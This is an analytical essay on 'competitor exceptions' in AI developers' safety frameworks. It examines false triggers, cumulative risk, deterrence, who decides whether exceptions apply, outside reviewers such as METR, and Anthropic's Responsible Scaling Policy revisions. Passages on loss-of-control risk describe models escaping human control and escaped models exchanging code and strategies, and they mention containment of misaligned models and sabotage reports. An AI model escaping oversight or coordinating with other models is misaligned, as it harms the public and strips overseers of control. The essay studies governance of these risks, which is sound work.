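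The more rivals a company watches, the more likely it is to misjudge at least one, even if it usually judges each correctly. Suppose it has five rivals, all of them careful, and a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging each one lax. If the errors are independent, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of judging all five correctly, and so a 41 percent chance of finding a false trigger. If it repeats the assessment with fresh evidence a year later, the chance of at least one false trigger across both rounds rises to 65 percent.

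Requiring an independent reviewer to agree with the company would make false triggers much less likely. If the reviewer had the same error rate as the company, the chance that both would be wrong about any one rival would be 1 percent, and the chance of a false trigger among the five would be about 5 percent. The reviewer's judgment would have to be independent of the company's, because two assessors who rely on the same rumour will tend to make the same mistake.

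The same arithmetic affects Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors, which applies only if all the relevant ones are demonstrably safe. If five competitors are safe and each has a 90 percent chance of convincing Anthropic of that, all five will convince it only 59 percent of the time. The other 41 percent of the time, Anthropic will have no duty to match them. Errors in judging competitors therefore make this duty apply too rarely, whereas they make OpenAI's exception available too often.

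In these examples, mistakes are random, but a company under competitive pressure has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. Williams and colleagues expect such biases to make misjudgements more likely.

### Does a second dangerous model add to the risk?

The third assessment is whether weaker safeguards would increase the total risk, which depends on the kind of risk. The companies' reasoning is most plausible for misuse, because if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help may change little. But Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for this to be true, even if the two models were equally capable.

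A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's can still add risk, because some bad actors may not know about the rival's unsafe model or be able to use it. They may be using a better-known product, especially if the unsafe model's dangerous abilities are not public knowledge. Switching to the unsafe model is probably easy in most cases, but running an open model on one's own computers can take more skill than using a chatbot. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and only 40 of them know about the unsafe model and can run it. A famous company that lowers its safeguards to the same level could also help the other 60.

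The third condition is that the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them. One model might be better at planning an attack, for example, and the other at writing the code for it.

Accidents are different because the harm depends on how many people use an unsafe model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a company with 200 million users will harm about 200 of them. A second company with the same error rate and 200 million new users will harm about 200 more, even though the first company's model was already unsafe.

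Loss-of-control risks also add up, because each model could escape human control without anyone choosing to misuse it. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping, two independent models with the same chance create a 1.99 percent risk that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues warn that the total risk could be higher if escaped models interacted, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

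Google partly follows this distinction. It lists rivals' weaker safeguards as a factor in accepting the risk of misuse, but not in deciding whether it has contained a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI's exception, by contrast, covers all three areas that its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's main concern is losing control. Of the four conditions, only the ban on a meaningful increase in risk could prevent OpenAI from using the exception for self-improvement.

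Williams and colleagues also show the flaw in asking only what one company adds to the risk. In their example, a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they caused together. Meta's test has the same flaw because it asks whether a catastrophe would have happened without "this particular model".

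### How small increases add up

Companies can together make the world much more dangerous even if each one assesses its own contribution perfectly. Suppose each of ten decisions to weaken safeguards raises the total risk by 5 percent of its current level, and the company responsible calls the increase small. After all ten, the total risk is 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Five companies could cause this increase by making two such decisions each.

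Small increases in risk can add up, which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised a similar concern about "risk creep". A company could prevent this by measuring every increase from a fixed date and limiting the total. If companies agreed not to raise the risk more than 10 percent above its 2025 level, two increases of 5 percent would break the limit, because together they raise the risk by 10.25 percent. OpenAI's clause sets no starting date, so OpenAI could measure each change against a level that earlier changes had already raised.

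Standards could also fall suddenly. Suppose full safeguards score 100 and one rival releases a model with safeguards that score 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still keep its promise to remain more protective. The other developers could then cite both the rival and OpenAI. In effect, the least responsible developer would set the standard for the rest, which Williams and colleagues describe as a race to the bottom. OpenAI wrote its condition to avoid such a race, but the condition gives little protection when a rival has almost no safeguards. The main constraint is again the word "meaningfully".

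### Can a threat to match keep rivals careful?

So far, the exception has been harmful or, at best, harmless, but economics suggests that it could also do good by making carelessness less profitable. In 1986 the economist Steven Salop argued that a shop's guarantee to match any lower price can keep prices high. Suppose two shops each buy the same kettle for $6 and sell 50 a week at $10, making a weekly profit of $200. A shop that cut its price to $9 and won every customer would make $300. If the other shop matched the cut at once, each would still sell 50 and make only $150, so neither shop makes the cut.

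An exception that lets a company match a competitor's weaker safeguards could deter the competitor from weakening them. Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 a year with strict safeguards. A company that weakens its safeguards alone earns 14, because it releases models sooner and takes customers from the other. If both weaken them, each earns 7, since neither gains an advantage and both lose public trust. Weakening safeguards is profitable if the other company doesn't respond, but if it responds immediately, the first company earns 7 instead of 10. The first company is then better off keeping its safeguards strict, so the exception protects the public without anyone using it.

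The response has to be quick. If the other company needs m months to notice and match the change, the careless one earns at an annual rate of 14 for those months and 7 for the rest of the year. Its total for the year is higher than 10 if m is more than about five. Shops learn of a competitor's price cut almost immediately because customers ask them to match it. An AI company might take much longer to notice that a rival has cut back its monitoring, particularly if it needs rigorous confirmation.

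The threat also fails to deter a developer that does not mind being matched. A company that releases open models on principle, or believes the dangers are imaginary, may carry on regardless of what its rivals do. Using the exception against such a developer leaves the public with two weakly protected models instead of one.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, but it also weakens the threat to relax them, because the careless rival would keep some of its advantage. Similarly, a price guarantee that covered only half of the difference would deter fewer price cuts. A company therefore cannot make the exception both as strong a deterrent and as safe to use as possible. The safer design is easier to defend because the people at risk have no say in the decision.

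Promises to match a rival's improvements create similar incentives from a different starting point. Under Anthropic's second scenario, careful competitors know that Anthropic will be at least as careful as they are, so it cannot exploit their caution. In the example, two companies that each promise to be strict if the other is could earn 10 each, but they could also earn 7 each indefinitely while each waits for the other to go first. OpenAI's exception avoids this problem because OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and needs a reason to lower them.

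Companies do sometimes match a competitor's stronger safety commitments. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. Companies can match a public statement this quickly because everyone can read it, but finding out whether a rival has actually slowed down takes much longer.

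### When companies misread each other

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms that limit their output to keep the price high, but can see only the market price and not what their rivals produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated by producing more, or only that demand was weak. To deter cheating, the firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed time before cooperating again. Nobody cheats in the model, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to carry out each one, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

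The AI companies in the earlier example would face the same problem if they could not see each other's safeguards. Suppose they earn 10, 14 or 7 per period, as before, and care as much about the future as about the present. Each watches for a warning sign, such as a leak or a run of harmful outputs. The sign appears in 10 percent of periods when both companies are careful and in 60 percent when one is not. Whenever it appears, both weaken their safeguards for a fixed number of periods.

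A company that secretly weakens its safeguards gains 4 immediately but raises the chance of a joint decline by 50 percentage points. If a decline lasts three periods, the company loses about 6.9 relative to its long-run average earnings, so the added risk creates an expected loss of about 3.5, too little to deter cheating. If a decline lasts four periods, the company loses about 8.6, and the expected loss of about 4.3 is just enough to deter it. Careful spells last ten periods on average, so with four-period declines, safeguards are weak in four of every fourteen periods, or 29 percent of the time, even though neither company ever cheats.

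Better information reduces this waste sharply. If false warnings appear in 2 percent of periods instead of 10, three periods of weak safeguards are enough to deter cheating, and safeguards are weak only about 6 percent of the time. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Common tests with published results would help companies tell whether a rival was careless or unlucky.

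A misread signal does more harm in AI safety than in pricing, for two reasons. A price war benefits customers, whereas weaker safeguards endanger the public. Also, the firms in Green and Porter's model resume cooperation after a set period, but OpenAI's exception has no end date and does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or turns out to have been careful all along. A single false trigger could therefore reduce protection for much longer than is needed to deter rivals.

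A company can also pressure a careless rival without weakening its own safeguards, by publishing evidence of the rival's conduct or urging governments and large customers to act. These measures may deter the rival less than fully matching its conduct would, especially if the rival has little reputation to lose. But if the accusation is mistaken, the company will still have its own safeguards in place.

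## Who decides that the exception applies?

Most AI companies decide for themselves whether an exception applies. A company that misjudges a rival can then weaken its safeguards by mistake, because nobody else has to agree with its judgment. In other fields, those who make a promise often have to share the decision about exceptions or accept someone else's.

| Who decides | What happens if an outsider disagrees |
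|---|---|
| The company alone | Usually nothing, because the outsider may never learn of the decision |
| The company, with published reasons | The outsider can criticise the reasons |
| The company, after an outside reviewer comments | The public learns of the disagreement, but the company can go ahead |
| An outside body that must agree | The company cannot use the exception |
| A court | The court can order the company to comply or pay damages |

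An exception is self-judging if it applies whenever the party relying on it says it does. It may still be self-judging if a company publishes its reasons for using it, since readers can dispute those reasons but cannot overrule the decision.

### When a promisor judges its own case

If a shopkeeper promises to buy a farmer's apples "if I feel like it", the shopkeeper has promised nothing. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. It cannot support a contract, so the farmer is free to sell the apples to someone else. A hollow pledge has the same defect, but readers who overlook the exception may still trust the company more because of it.

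Many ordinary contracts let one side decide whether it is satisfied, and courts usually uphold them by requiring that side to decide in good faith. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), Mattei, a developer, had agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping centre, on condition that his agents obtained leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that Mattei had never been bound, because he could always have called the leases unsatisfactory. The Supreme Court of California ruled for Mattei, because his duty to judge the leases honestly was enough to make his promise binding.

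The court applied a stricter test to clauses about commercial value or mechanical fitness, asking whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. It thought the quality of a lease depended on too many considerations for that test to work. A capability threshold is more like mechanical fitness, because a second laboratory can repeat the tests. Judging whether a rival has a "significant lead" is more like judging a lease, so a court would probably ask only whether the company was honest. That is a weak safeguard against a company that sincerely overrates its own precautions.

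Courts can also examine how a party reached its decision. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a testing company suspected that someone else had taken the SAT, an American university entrance test, for a student whose score had risen by 410 points. The company could cancel doubtful scores, but it had promised to consider any evidence the student offered. New York's highest court held that a party with discretion must not use it arbitrarily or irrationally, and found that the company had not properly considered his evidence. The court ordered the company to consider the evidence in good faith, but did not order it to release the score.

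The UK Supreme Court developed a similar test in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). A ship's engineer had disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if "in the opinion of the Company" his own wilful act had caused his death. BP's investigators thought suicide was the most likely explanation, and a manager refused the payment. The judges asked whether BP had considered the right matters, ignored the wrong ones and reached a conclusion that a reasonable employer could reach. They did not decide for themselves how the engineer had died. By three to two, they held that BP had failed the test. The investigators had been trying to make ships safer, and the manager adopted their conclusion without asking whether the evidence was strong enough for such a serious finding against an employee.

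An AI company would make the same mistake if it relied on its sales staff's comparison with a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards. Outsiders can apply the *Braganza* test to a pledge without knowing the right answer, but they need to see what the company considered. The two dissenting judges thought BP's decision reasonable, so the test leaves room for disagreement even when a court has all the evidence.

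### The WTO's security exception

Governments have argued for decades about who decides whether the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT applies. The article lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as a war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States reads "which it considers" as covering the whole clause, including whether such a situation exists. On that reading, the government's own judgment is final, and a WTO panel has nothing to review.

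A panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued, with American support, that the panel could not examine its reasons. The panel disagreed. It held that a panel determines as a question of fact whether there is an emergency, while the government decides in good faith whether its action is necessary. The government must explain which security interests are at stake, and the action must be at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

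WTO panels took a similar approach in December 2022, when they ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium in 2018, citing national security and a worldwide glut of metal. The panels found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations. The American government replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions, and that the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore never became binding.

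The 2019 panel's division could be useful in an AI pledge. An outsider could decide whether a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is a question of fact, and the company could choose its response. But for an exception like OpenAI's, the response is the more dangerous part. Even if an outsider confirmed that a rival had released such a model, OpenAI would still judge whether weakening its own safeguards would "meaningfully" increase the risk.

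A self-judging clause can also come with a duty to give reasons. In 2008 the International Court of Justice considered a treaty that let France refuse Djibouti's request for a criminal case file if France thought sharing it would harm its essential interests. The court accepted that the decision was France's, but found that France had broken the treaty by refusing without giving reasons.

Defenders of the American position can point out that governments rarely invoked Article XXI in its first seventy years, even though no panel had ruled on its limits. Each government probably feared that others would copy a flimsy excuse and use it against its own exporters. AI companies have less reason for restraint, because if rivals copy a company's excuse for weaker safeguards, much of the harm falls on the public.

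### An expert panel for AGI

Under OpenAI's earlier contracts with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI could therefore have limited the rights of its largest investor by declaring that it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

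Requiring a panel's approval gives much stronger protection than any AI safety framework. Microsoft had the bargaining power to insist on this requirement, and billions of dollars depended on the panel's decision. The public has no comparable power over a safety pledge. Even so, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI weakens the argument that outsiders can never judge an advanced AI system's capabilities, because OpenAI accepted outside judgment on a much vaguer question than whether a model can help make a known weapon.

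In April 2026, before OpenAI had declared AGI, the companies amended their agreement so that the revenue payments run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. This removed the panel's main financial task. Fixed dates and amounts are easier to apply than a contested milestone, and both companies evidently preferred them.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

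At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI specifies that it cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. No outsider has to agree that a rival has triggered the competitor exception, but OpenAI must publicly disclose its reasons for using it.

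Outside experts have only an optional role. OpenAI's advisory group "may opt" to consult them, and the company arranges independent tests of a model if it thinks they are warranted and they are feasible. Under its separate framework for meeting legal requirements, OpenAI takes account of external experts "as available and appropriate" when it justifies accepting a risk.

Anthropic gives outsiders a larger role, but they seldom have a say in whether a term that depends on competitors applies. Anthropic expects to "have to use our best judgment" when it knows too little about its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy. That officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give approval when marginal risk is central. This is a real check,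 but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version omits too much.

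The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review for the August 2026 report and should request one next time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They cannot block a release, and the policy does not ask them to rule on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. A separate outside review, held about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

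### What a reviewer without a veto can achieve

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

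The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, each could still have believed there was a 40 percent chance that the model met the threshold. Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted each of them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said this. METR also doubted the premise that risk stays low until AI can do all of a researcher's job. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

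METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The review led Anthropic to plan a correction to its claim about the survey. METR published one version of its review for the original report and another for the expected revision. METR (2026) also promised to publish an update if the revised report contained unexpected changes that affected its opinion. Readers learned from the review how thin the main evidence was. But the review did not show what happens when a reviewer rejects a company's conclusion, because METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but it did not do so or redact anything.

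The same terms applied to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of Anthropic's August report and was based only on the internal version. METR had much more access for two assessments published in November. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. As a result, the public could not check most of the reasons for METR's verdict.

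In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while adding in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

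A factor of two matters because doubling the pace of AI progress is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for "highly capable" models, which can trigger the duties to delay and the compulsory outside review. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended share-sale filing that it had done so, based on the progress it expected. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have contributed to this conclusion, but Anthropic had already been moving towards it.

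Critical comment can deter a company from making a doubtful decision by increasing what it would lose. In the earlier worked example, the company loses 2 by complying in ordinary times and 6 by openly breaking its pledge. Suppose that it can claim an exception and lose only the trust damaged by a critical review. If that loss is 1, the company will claim the exception even when the emergency is imaginary. If it is 3, the company will comply. A reviewer whose consent is required has more influence, because going ahead without consent is an open breach, with a loss of 6. But with no court to enforce the pledge, even that reviewer could not stop a company that would lose 10 by complying.

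### Secret information and slow decisions

Companies can object that an outsider doesn't know enough to decide. The decision may depend on unreleased models, security weaknesses and intelligence about a rival, which a company cannot safely share with everyone who wants to check its claim. Some secrecy is justified. For example, Anthropic's concern that METR's evidence could speed up other developers is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

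A company can give a few outsiders access without giving it to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests on a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Altman promised "employee level" access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the pilot but agreed that it fell short.

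In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. The paper calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The assessors will have enough access to catch some false claims about OpenAI's own models, but they have no power to decide whether an exception applies.

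An outsider could even know more than the company when judging a competitor exception. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see all of each other's safeguards, but METR has worked inside both companies. If both allowed it, a body like METR could compare their protections and report only which were stronger. It would need to be independent of both, which is hard in a field with few qualified reviewers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

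The complaint about speed has more support. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Companies can decide much faster. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model.

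However, OpenAI's overnight decision led to stricter safeguards, and a pledge need not make a company wait for permission to be more careful. A company needs outside approval only when it wants to do less than it promised, and it can keep its existing safeguards in place while the outsider decides. The delay then costs the company money, and the company may fall behind its competitors. The delay endangers the public only in unusual cases, such as a cyberattack that defenders could stop with an unreleased model.

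American law on secret surveillance has a procedure for urgent decisions that rest on secret evidence. The government normally needs approval from a special court, whose judges can see classified material. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately, but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence. Critics of the court point out that it usually hears only the government's side and approves nearly all applications, so a similar reviewer for AI pledges would need somebody to argue against the company. A refusal after the fact would do less good if the company had already released a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

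## What if the company can simply rewrite the pledge?

A company that can rewrite its pledge does not need anyone to agree that an exception applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented case, because the company keeps old versions online and changed the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. The policy had an exception for cases where rivals were careless, but Anthropic did not invoke it.

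### The exceptions in versions 1 and 2

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes the policy's example: a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. A rival with a better product and looser safeguards would not have met that description.

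Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by no longer requiring an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put this exception in a footnote. The main text still called the policy a public commitment, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have thought the promise was unconditional.

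| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broadened the exception; allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its security had to stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Withdrew the general promise to pause; introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
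| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose redactions in its risk reports |

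Some of the early changes followed Anthropic's failures to comply. The policy's web page lists several from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and in one area it did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Version 2.0 extended the limit to six months and dropped the numerical buffer. Anthropic said that the three-month limit had led to rushed tests, that nobody could yet calculate the buffer with confidence, and that the lapses posed minimal risk. These are reasonable arguments, but if a company relaxes its rules whenever it breaks them, its pledge ends up describing what it would have done anyway.

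In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. It explained that the standard was meant for models that could help many people with basic technical training make weapons, and that such people were more likely to get help by tricking a model than through an employee who stole it. That may well be right, but a company's view that certain protections are unnecessary deserves more scrutiny when the company is about to have to provide them.

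### Changing the promise without using the exception

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several earlier promises, such as protection against theft by hostile states, became recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic justified changing its pledge by arguing against pausing unilaterally, but it conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the pledge because of an event it expected, although exceptions are meant to deal with such events if they happen.

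The trigger in version 2 required only that a rival be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which was not quite the feared situation. Anthropic might have been able to argue that some rival already met that test. It would then have needed evidence about the rival's model and safeguards, and it would have had to make a serious case for regulation to the government. Anthropic amended the policy instead, so it did not have to prove anything about a competitor.

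An amendment also lasts longer than an exception. In the earlier worked example, a company that loses 4 each time it invokes its exception loses an average of 2.2 a year by keeping its pledge. Suppose it can instead weaken the pledge, losing 5 in trust once and then an average of 1 a year. The initial loss is larger than that from invoking the exception once, but the company then saves 1.2 a year and recovers the 5 in just over four years. It can also amend the pledge without an emergency to justify the change. A well-designed exception therefore does little to hold a company to its pledge if the pledge is easy to amend.

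### Why Anthropic said it had to change

In a statement released with the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.

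One reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

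Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and said it might be unable to build some safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, considered security designed to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

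Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision more bluntly in an interview with *TIME*. He said that stopping training at Anthropic would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed an escape clause in his 2024 essay, led the work on version 3 at Anthropic. He and the company also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, staff were under pressure to conclude that it had not. The public would then get a misleading picture of the danger because the company had promised to act on it.

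This is probably the best argument for the change. The survey of 16 staff that METR found inadequate was about such a threshold. But the pressure arises only because the company that would have to pause also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic could have relieved it by keeping the promise to pause and letting an outsider make that decision, but it chose to keep the decision and make crossing the threshold less consequential.

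Anthropic's conduct since then gives the argument some support. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its new threshold for automated research. Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a pause, which may have made the declaration easier to make. It also meant that the declaration did less to protect people than it would have under a policy that required a pause.

### What the critics had relied on

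Many critics regarded the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. Some critics said Anthropic employees had presented the policy as binding, and that people had chosen jobs because of it. Others argued that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can withdraw it at any time.

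Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the complaints about reliance, but was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who had promised what to whom. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence, though, because people have little reason to explain their career decisions publicly. Whatever employees said in private, Anthropic had called the policy a commitment in its own summary.

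Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers writing in their own names, began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, they reasoned, while publishing a report that finds the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would draw less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

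But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noted that the footnote had always made the promise conditional. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, leave the promise in place and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that the company wouldn't follow. They argued that using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot.

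That objection also applies to version 3. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its own contribution to the risk is small, so the temptation to understate the risk remains, although the disclosure and approval requirements are better checks on it. Anthropic could have added the same checks to the old exception without withdrawing the promise.

The new policy also starts from weaker safeguards. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3, it must go beyond the weaker ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more. Because Anthropic doesn't otherwise promise stronger safeguards, it doesn't have to explain why it hasn't adopted them.

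### How the threshold kept moving

Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research show how much a company can alter a pledge by redefining a term. Until February 2026, a model reached the first level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them.

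On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level. The only remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.0 also removed the duty to produce an affirmative case, although Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at the new threshold.

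Anthropic did publish a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its February conclusion, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. But it removed a threshold just as it was losing confidence that its models were below that threshold.

The April revision specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two such years' progress in one, a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

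Version 3.4 also settled how the threshold applies when AI tools speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the rate from what it would have been, but Anthropic does not count the threshold as met because the overall rate has not risen. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress in such a case may well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating.

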